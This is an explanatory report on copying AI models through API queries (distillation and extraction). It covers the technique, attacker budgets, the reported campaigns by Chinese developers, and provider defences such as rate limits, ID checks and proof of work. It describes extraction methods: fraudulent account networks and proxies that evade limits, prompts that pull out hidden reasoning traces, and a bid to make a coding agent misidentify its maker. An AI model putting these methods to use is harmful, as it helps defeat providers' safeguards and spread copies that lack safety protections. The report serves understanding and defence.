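# Preventing the copying of AI models through repeated queries: technical limits, contracts and their enforcement

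## How a model can be copied through its answers

Companies that run large AI models and sell access to them, called providers, mostly keep the models on their own computers. A customer's program sends a query, usually a piece of text, through an API (application programming interface) and receives the model's answer. A query together with its answer is called an exchange. The customer never receives the model itself, but can keep the answers and use them to train a different model.

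Engineers call that kind of training distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The technique is common, and it is legitimate when the teacher's owner allows it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers a fast, cheap option. Academics also distil commercial models, and companies mostly accept this as long as nobody builds a commercial rival.

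Extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters through queries without the provider's permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes copiers who use legitimate API access to clone selected abilities of a model, whereas earlier thieves would have had to break into the provider's network.

Providers say that copying is a safety risk because copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as those against helping to make bioweapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) sets out this concern. Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that companies had already released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

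### Origins

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to get the accuracy of a very large model, or of many models averaged together, into one small enough to serve to many users. They credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with having shown earlier that this was possible. Their own starting point was that a classifier's output contains more than its top choice. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a car also gives some small probability to "truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between those two wrong answers carries information about how the network generalises. To make such small probabilities count in training, they divided the teacher's raw scores *z* by a "temperature" *T* before turning them into probabilities:

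*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A higher *T* flattens the distribution, and the student trains to match the flattened version. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained without the teacher's probabilities made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single number, the student's learned bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

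The unfriendly use appeared in the research literature a year later, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The researchers studied services that sold predictions from fairly simple models and returned a confidence value with each one. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each of *d* input numbers *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *β*, and converts the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x*+*β*)). Each confidence value gives one equation in the *d* + 1 unknowns (the weights and *β*), so *d* + 1 queries are generally enough to find them. The researchers attacked models of their own, and copied one on Amazon's service exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

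### Four steps

Copying a language model is more like compiling a textbook than solving equations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the process into four stages in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*.

The copier first chooses prompts that cover the skills the student is supposed to learn. These can come from existing collections of questions, or the copier can generate them. The copier then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. Only this stage passes through the provider's computers, so it is the only one the provider can watch or interfere with directly. In the third stage, the copier trains the student. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts an existing model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answer for each prompt. Finally, the copier tests the student on questions that were not in the training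 set.

How good a copy is depends on how it is measured. Liu and colleagues separate capability, meaning how many tasks the student gets right, from fidelity, meaning how closely its answers resemble the teacher's. They used a teacher with 70 billion parameters, a student with 8 billion, and 1,000 queries. A student trained to imitate the teacher's full answers averaged 61.1% accuracy on six benchmarks, with a fidelity score of 0.337. A method that kept little more than the bare solutions produced almost the same accuracy, 61.05%, but a fidelity score of only 0.073. The second student may satisfy a copier who wants a rival product, and its lower fidelity gives anyone trying to prove the copying less resemblance to point to.

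More queries did not reliably help. When Liu and colleagues went from 1,000 queries to 10,000, the accuracy of plain imitation stayed about level and its fidelity fell sharply. This is weak evidence about large operations, because the student was already a competent model before it saw any of the teacher's answers, and the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 ran to millions of exchanges.

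### Behaviour and parameters

Distillation does not reproduce the teacher's parameters, and the student in such an experiment has its own. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that are set during training and determine what a model does. Toner estimates that a leading model's parameters fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone who steals that file gets everything the model can do, without the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can modify the model at will.

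The 2016 result is far from recovering a frontier model. If each number takes two bytes, a two-terabyte weights file holds a trillion numbers, and an API that returns only text does not supply a trillion clean equations to solve for them. The provider's software has usually drawn the words at random from the model's probabilities, which the model computes from its weights through many nonlinear layers. Even a complete record of the model's behaviour would not identify the weights file, because swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, changes the file but leaves every answer the same. Researchers have recovered the last layer of a production model, but only where the API returned more than text.

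A model can be copied without access to its weights. Hinton and colleagues proposed that a network's knowledge is better thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs than as a set of parameter values. A student model of a different size and design can approximate that mapping. How well it does so depends on which parts of the mapping the prompts covered.

It also depends on the copier's other resources. The developer of a large student model still needs a base model trained on trillions of words, people who know how to train it, and the chips to train it on. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development, chiefly by supplying training data, but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep close behind American ones. The US signals-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) go much further in a joint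 advisory on Chinese developers' copying of American models, calling distillation the core of those developers' strategy.

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence of how badly the companies wanted the answers, but weaker evidence of how much the answers improved their models, which would take a comparison with the same models trained without them. The extracted text looks small, at billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) according to the advisory, compared with training sets of several trillion words. But volume is a poor guide to its value, since a little well-chosen material late in training can change a model a good deal. Still, Toner's more cautious reading seems better supported by the public evidence, though the agencies may know things they have not published.

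### Reasoning traces and grades

Answers are more useful for training a copy when they include a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many current models write before the final answer. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace contains the steps and can run to pages. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a student model trained on traces learns how to break a problem into parts as well as what to answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally show customers a summary of the trace instead of the original, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that copiers have tried to obtain the full version.

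A copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a student attempts a task, something scores its attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring is often the difficult part to supply. A copier can obtain it by sending the student's attempts to the teacher with a marking scheme, as Anthropic found in one of the campaigns it reported. The student then gets feedback on its own mistakes, which a collection of the teacher's answers does not provide. Because a grade can be very short, summarising the teacher's reasoning trace does little to make the grade less useful. Anthropic also describes a use in which the teacher writes tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on.

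### What the copier has to work with

A claim that a defence works means little without knowing the copier's resources. Libon and colleagues describe these as a triple (*Q*, *D*, *P*). The query budget *Q* is the total number of queries the copier can make. The data budget *D* is the number of distinct prompts available. The interface profile *P* covers what the API lets a user send, what the provider does to the output, and what comes back. Anything the copier does on its own machines, such as sorting answers or training the student, is not counted, because the provider cannot control it.

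Earlier work usually treated *Q* and *D* as one number, assuming that the copier asks each question once. An invented example shows what this misses. Two firms want a student that can answer tax questions, and each can make 4,000 queries. One has 1,000 distinct questions and the other has 4,000. Suppose the teacher is right seven times in ten, independently on each try, and both firms can recognise a right answer.

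The second firm asks everything once and gets about 2,800 correct answers to different questions. The first can put a question up to four times. It will fail on 0.3⁴ of its questions, about 8 in 1,000, and so ends up with 992 correct answers. The same *Q* has produced nearly three times as much material for the firm with the larger *D*. Now let the provider cap both firms at 1,500 queries. The second drops to about 1,050 correct answers. The first hardly notices, since it stops asking once it has a right answer and needed only some 1,400 queries to begin with. (Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the 992 is optimistic.)

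*D* is a real constraint because good prompts are expensive to produce in quantity, but the provider has little control over it. Providers can act on *Q* and *P*, which interact. Tramèr and colleagues found that when services withheld confidence values and returned only labels, making close copies of some models took up to a hundred times as many queries. This change in *P* made a given *Q* much less useful for copying.

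### Who commits to what

Limits of this kind exist alongside commitments, which are stated promises about copying or the response to it. Users promise not to train rival models. Anthropic's terms forbid using its Claude models to develop competing ones, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in June. Google's terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission.

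Resellers, including cloud platforms and aggregators, can agree to check their customers. Aggregators offer many companies' models through a single connection. The provider may see only the reseller, so it relies heavily on the reseller to make these checks. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators that automatically obscure who the user is. They also describe a grey market of proxy networks, which are resellers that spread customers' queries over many accounts and hide who sent them.

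Providers say they will limit access and respond when they find copying. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was detecting suspicious traffic, sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and tightening verification for the kinds of account that copiers most often abused. It was also developing ways to make answers less useful for training. Google's warning that extraction "may be subject to takedowns and legal action" is looser, because "may" does not commit Google to act.

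Governments can threaten punishments that no company can impose. Publishing an advisory is a milder step, and all three immediate actions the American agencies recommend are for companies to take.

A promise or threat is credible if its maker will have reason to carry it out when the time comes. A commitment is enforceable if others can detect a breach, prove it and penalize it. A university group with nothing to sell gains little by building a rival to the teacher, so its promise not to do so is credible even if nobody can check. A company whose next product depends on the teacher's answers has a strong reason to break the same promise, so its promise can be relied on only about as far as it can be enforced.

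A threat can enforce a user's promise not to copy a model only if the provider is willing to carry it out and doing so would hurt the copier. A provider will readily close an account it has caught copying, because it loses only one customer. But if the copier can open another account the next day, the closure does the copier little harm and the promise remains unenforceable. A lawsuit against a company abroad can have the opposite problem. A judgment might hurt the copier badly, but the case may be so slow and expensive, and the chance of collecting so poor, that the provider would rather not sue.

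## The extraction campaigns reported since 2024

Most public accusations of extraction are against Chinese companies, and the first to attract wide attention was against DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled some of the best American ones. That month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had drawn on OpenAI's models, as Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each gave more detail about what they had found on their own services.

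### What the providers found

OpenAI sent a memorandum to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February. According to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI had seen users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees develop ways around its access restrictions, using intermediaries that hid the source of their requests, and the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. OpenAI called this part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). Most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

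Google Threat Intelligence Group named no companies in the report it published the same day. It had found private firms and researchers around the world trying to copy Gemini's abilities, but had seen no direct attacks on leading models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. In one campaign, somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning traces. Google inferred from the wide range of tasks in the prompts that the aim was to copy Gemini's general reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces.

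Anthropic gave the fullest account, on 23 February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June it wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba, whose Qwen laboratory makes a widely used family of models, of another campaign. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, this campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, which is about 640,000 a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the queries concentrated on software engineering and on the reasoning a model needs to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself with software tools.

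| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the queries sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grades for use in training; harmless versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools |
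| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering; agents' reasoning |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February report, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the companies, for less than 1%. In some of its queries, DeepSeek asked Claude for acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

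Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and behaved identically and in sync, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, so Anthropic could compare its timing with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

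Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and supports American export controls on advanced chips. Some people had taken China's rapid progress as a sign that the controls were failing, and Anthropic used the campaigns to argue that much of that progress came from American models. The providers have mostly taken their evidence to Congress instead of suing, so the companies have not had to answer it in court. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that the providers had not sued because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

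A provider is well placed to know who is using its service, and OpenAI independently named DeepSeek. It is harder to establish how the answers were used, because developers also query rival models to compare them with their own, and Anthropic could not observe anyone's training run. But a comparison would hardly need 13 million exchanges, and grading tasks like DeepSeek's make much more sense as part of training.

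### How proxy networks operate

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese developer who wants it needs an intermediary, such as a proxy network. The network's operator collects accounts, some with the provider and some with cloud platforms that resell its models. When the provider closes one account, the operator replaces it with another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

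The network also carried requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect. Traffic from a proxy network is therefore not in itself a sign of distillation, since some customers may simply want to use Claude. But proxy operators charge by use, as Wildeford and Bearman point out, so they earn more when copiers collect more.

These services, which the American agencies nickname "transfer stations", resell access at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some copiers also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also describe systems that switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. As a result, each provider sees only part of a campaign. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts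 of different types to reach Claude by several routes, and Anthropic says this variety made it harder to recognise them as one operation.

### The US government's allegations

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. In July, six days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, he accused the company of building an internal platform for distilling American models, using it on Anthropic's Fable, and acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026).

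In a joint advisory issued on 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extraction, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four in Anthropic's reports. The agencies say the extraction began by late 2024 and involved millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They often name both the model queried and the model trained on its answers. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly used several Claude and Gemini models for its M2 and tried to convince Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

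Such details make the allegations easier to check, and some of them do not fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, and those teachers came out in August and September 2025, so they cannot have contributed to the original models. The agencies may mean later updates that DeepSeek released under the same names, but Sonnet 4.5 is too recent even for the period they give. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on it. These errors do not refute the main claim, but they suggest that somebody combined lists of the models each company had used without working out which teacher had contributed to which student.

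The advisory also appears to draw partly on the providers' own reports. It repeats MiniMax's 24-hour switch and the proxy network with tens of thousands of accounts, which Anthropic had already reported, so these details are not independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings. The agencies may have their own intelligence for the rest, but the public cannot tell how much.

They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld observes that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state organised the campaigns.

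The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the extracted data. DeepSeek probably paid little for the queries themselves. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million tokens for Fable. At that price, the 150,000 answers that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost $75,000 if each ran to 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek used other teacher models as well, but its purchases would have to be many times larger to change the $5.6 million much. The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" means what American companies had spent on developing the teacher models.

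### What Chinese documents show

Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers comes from their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an article that AsiaOne published in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

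Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. This matters more than the university's experiment because Alibaba sells AI services and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its answers to develop competing models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

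These papers describe thousands of examples rather than millions, and they do not mention fraudulent accounts. They show that training on answers from American models was routine enough that researchers published their methods under their own names. Other Chinese papers are harder to regard as ordinary research. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* identifies work on distilling models without detection, much of it by researchers with ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

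The government documents that Reuters found encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but contain no instruction to distil American models. They are compatible with the agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, but do not support the idea that Beijing ordered them.

### China's reply

The Chinese government denies the accusations. Its embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest response in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations had no actual evidence or legal basis. It added that Chinese models had come out too soon after the leading American ones for copying to explain them, and that many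 American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry again called the claims groundless after the September advisory. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

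The timing argument is somewhat persuasive against the claim that a whole model such as Kimi K3 was derived from Fable, because the early stages of training take months. It is much less persuasive against the claim that Fable's answers were used near the end of training. MiniMax's quick change of target shows how soon a company can start collecting answers from a new teacher model. The ministry's statements also do not mention the shared payment methods and the request data that led Anthropic to named researchers.

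In private, Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but told US Commerce Department officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. The companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memorandum, and Alibaba did not immediately respond about Anthropic's letter.

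American developers do distil Chinese models. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that this gave Thinking Machines a legal way to learn from it, whereas the providers of GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use of their answers. The coding company Cursor also used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Such cases are a good argument against treating distillation itself as theft, but they do little to excuse a company that opened thousands of accounts under false pretences.

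Some American companies worry about the same confusion. In July the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from taking data without authorisation. The signatories wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies for unauthorised taking, according to Caixin Global.

The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss when it concerns copyright. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that leading American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. A company that defends that practice in court is in an awkward position when it objects to others training on its model's answers, though it can still point to the fake accounts and the contract terms.

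### How much the copying contributed

Toner thought the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models was strong, but she considered other factors at least as important to their progress, including the inventiveness of Chinese scientists and engineers and the theft of secrets through hacking and insiders. In November, a US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

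Wildeford and Bearman call the size of the copying's effect "unclear and disputed", although they want the United States to impose sanctions on the copiers. They explain that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with the rest of a student model's training and do not always improve the result. They also worry that extraction makes Chinese companies look more self-sufficient than they are, which could lead American officials to overestimate them, as officials overestimated Soviet missile production during the Cold War.

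Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a model was trained on another model's answers. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged it "somewhat distilled" and at least four months behind the best closed models, most likely six. The gap was smaller in post-training, when a model learns to answer questions and carry out tasks, than in pre-training, when it learns from an enormous body of text. One would expect this if Fable's answers had helped, since developers use such answers mainly in post-training. But a company with too few chips might show the same pattern without any copying, because pre-training a large model takes so much computing power.

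Kratsios's April memorandum complicates the government's position. According to ASIS International, he argued that distilled models may seem comparable to the originals only on selected benchmarks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quoted his warning that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results. If he is right, the benchmarks exaggerate what extraction has achieved, and some of the catching up that Washington attributes to it has not happened.

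Anthropic accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign than those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. If the attribution is correct, Claude's answers were worth having even for a company with a great deal of data from its other businesses. Shopping and payment records probably don't help much in teaching a model to write software. Before that accusation, soon after Anthropic's February report, the newsletter interconnect had suggested that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax resorted to distillation because they were independent laboratories without the data that a big technology group gets from its other businesses. This explanation was reasonable at the time, but it would not account for Alibaba.

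Neither the companies nor their accusers have published a comparison of any disputed model with the same model trained without the extracted answers. Until someone does, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that extraction saved these developers time and money on post-training, particularly for coding and agents, the focus of nearly all the campaigns in Anthropic's reports.

The claim that copies lose the teacher's safeguards has a similar gap. Neither Anthropic nor Kratsios, who said distillation lets copiers deliberately strip out security protocols, offered a test of it. The claim is plausible, because a copier who asks only about software collects answers with hardly any refusals, so the student learns to program without learning what to refuse. Whether the student then helps someone make a weapon depends largely on the safety training its own developer gives it. To measure the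 effect of distillation, a researcher would have to give the student the same dangerous requests before and after it trained on the teacher's answers. Comparing the finished student with the teacher would not be enough, because the student may have had weak safeguards to begin with.

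## Limits on accounts, volume and price

Providers limit how much each customer can use their models, partly to share out computing capacity and partly to prevent abuse. These limits reduce how many queries a copier can make, and would be a strong defence if every copier had only one account.

### How the limits work

A rate limit caps how fast a customer can use the service, usually in requests or tokens per minute. A quota caps total use over a day or a month, sometimes as a sum of money. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for API customers, gives the company's limits as of November 2026. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, and each allowance refills continuously instead of resetting every minute. The API may therefore enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

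Anthropic also puts customers in tiers, most of which have a monthly spending cap. The limits below are for Claude Fable 5.2. The last two columns assume 3,000-token answers at $50 per million tokens, the price Fortune gave for Fable, and exclude the cost of the prompts.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Output tokens per minute | Answers before the cap | Time to reach the cap at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
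| Start | $500 | 100,000 | about 3,300 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Build | $1,000 | 300,000 | about 6,700 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | 800,000 | about 1.3 million | 3.5 days |

The monthly cap restricts a copier more than the per-minute limits do, because someone compiling a training set can usually wait. On these assumptions, though, a single customer on the Scale tier could buy 16 million answers, about the number in Anthropic's February report, for $2.4 million over a year without exceeding any limit. Anthropic's largest customers negotiate their own limits and have no monthly cap.

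New customers often start below the standard limits, and Anthropic raises the limits automatically as they build up a history. Under the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer who had bought $400 of credit moved straight to the fourth tier, the highest with a fixed price. By August 2026, Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* stated that customers could not move up a tier by making a deposit or purchase. A copier now has to keep an account in good standing for a while before it can collect many of the model's responses.

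### Why limits on each account do not cap the total

Anthropic applies these limits to each organisation separately, so a copier can get more answers by opening more accounts:

total exchanges = accounts × exchanges per account before closure

The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 667 each. Anyone who uses an AI model at work could send that many in a few months. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or about 26 a day. A limit strict enough to stop accounts like these would also stop many ordinary customers. Under the Start tier's current spending cap, 24,000 accounts could collect 80 million answers in a month, so spending caps were probably not the copiers' main constraint.

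The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic. If that means fewer than 1,000, each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges, while the other accounts in the report averaged under 600. A lower cap per account might have caught Moonshot's busiest accounts, but Moonshot could have spread the same queries over more of them.

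More accounts cost more money, however:

cost = accounts × price of an account + tokens × price per token

The price of an account includes whatever the copier spends on opening it and getting it past the provider's checks. In a hypothetical case, a copier collects 16 million answers of 3,000 tokens each from a model that costs $15 per million tokens. Those 48 billion tokens would cost $720,000, excluding the price of the accounts.

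The answers cost little compared with training a large model. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 30.84 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, or 86 times the cost of the answers. This comparison overstates the saving from copying, because the copier still needs a trained model to start from. A fairer comparison might be with the cost of getting the same material from another source. Forty-eight billion tokens is roughly 36 billion words, and paying people even one cent a word to write them would cost $360 million. A developer could also generate text with its own models for the price of the computing, but the text would be only as good as those models.

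In the invented example, each exchange costs the copier 4.5 cents in tokens, plus the price of an account divided by the number of exchanges it lasts. If each account lasts 667 exchanges, accounts would have to cost $30 each to double the copier's bill. If the provider closed accounts after 67 exchanges instead, the same $30 accounts would bring the bill to nearly $8 million. Account closures are therefore a serious obstacle only when they happen quickly and new accounts are expensive.

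### Raising the price of an account

Checking who is opening an account is the most direct way to make accounts harder to obtain. As of November 2026, OpenAI may require a customer to verify a business, a person or both before using certain models and features, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. A person must show a physical government-issued ID and sometimes take a selfie. A business gives its legal name and address, and often a registration number and documents, which OpenAI may check against official records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The limit was looser when OpenAI introduced ID checks in April 2025. One ID could then verify an organisation every 90 days, or about four a year, Singh reported in Business Standard.

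If each person is limited to one account, a network of 24,000 verified accounts needs 24,000 people with acceptable identity documents. Copiers may find people willing to lend their identities, but they will probably have to pay them. The check's main weakness is that it covers only some of what OpenAI sells. Customers who fail it keep the access they already had, so it does not affect a copier who is satisfied with the models available without verification.

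Anthropic has used identity checks more sparingly. In August 2026, its *Identity verification on Claude* said the checks were for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that from 8 July the company could ask for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said this would apply to a small number of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that preventing distillation might be one motive. But the revised policy did not cover API customers or business subscriptions, so it could affect only copiers using consumer accounts.

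Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and startups in February. The Alibaba campaign, which used almost 25,000 accounts, began two months later. In September, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reported a further accusation that Chinese laboratories had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their own customers' prompts to Claude and pass off the answers as their own. These cases show that large numbers of accounts were still available, though they do not prove that the new checks failed, since the copiers may have opened the accounts earlier or by other routes.

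Payment checks can also raise the price, for example if a provider refuses to let one card pay for many accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, so Anthropic evidently did not enforce such a rule strictly at the time. A strict rule would inconvenience companies that pay for several teams with one card, and it would remove a clue that helped Anthropic connect the accounts.

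Regional restrictions do not seem to have made access to American models scarce in China, though they ought to make it more expensive, since customers there have to pay an intermediary. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the market had grown rapidly. SecureWorld's report that these services charge a fraction of the official price is stronger evidence of easy access. The discount may come from sharing subscriptions among many users, but resellers could hardly offer it if each account cost them much to obtain.

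These checks also burden honest users. Techzine noted that some jurisdictions treat facial templates as biometric data, and SC Media reported that users had criticised Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, for its data retention policies and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. OpenAI does not let its staff override a failed verification and gives no further details of the decision. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a 2025 post on its forum, a long-standing customer complained that OpenAI had refused access without explanation after an outside service had accepted the ID. One complaint doesn't show how often such refusals happen, but a mistaken refusal harms a customer with one account much more than a copier with thousands.

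### Making customers pay in computing time

A provider can also require customers to do computational work in exchange for answers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving each answer, and that the puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model.

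The puzzle has long been used in computer security. The provider sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with *k* zeros. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking series of bits, so the computer can find such an ending only by trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. The provider can check a solution with a single calculation.

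To choose *k*, the provider estimates how much information each answer reveals. It trains a panel of models on its own data (up to 250 in the experiments) and has them vote on the query. The answer reveals little if the votes agree and more if they are split. The provider adds up these estimates for each customer and compares the total with that expected from an ordinary customer after the same number of queries. If the two totals differ by *x*, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows as 1.0075ˣ. A difference of 100 roughly doubles the time, and a difference of 1,000 multiplies it by more than 1,700.

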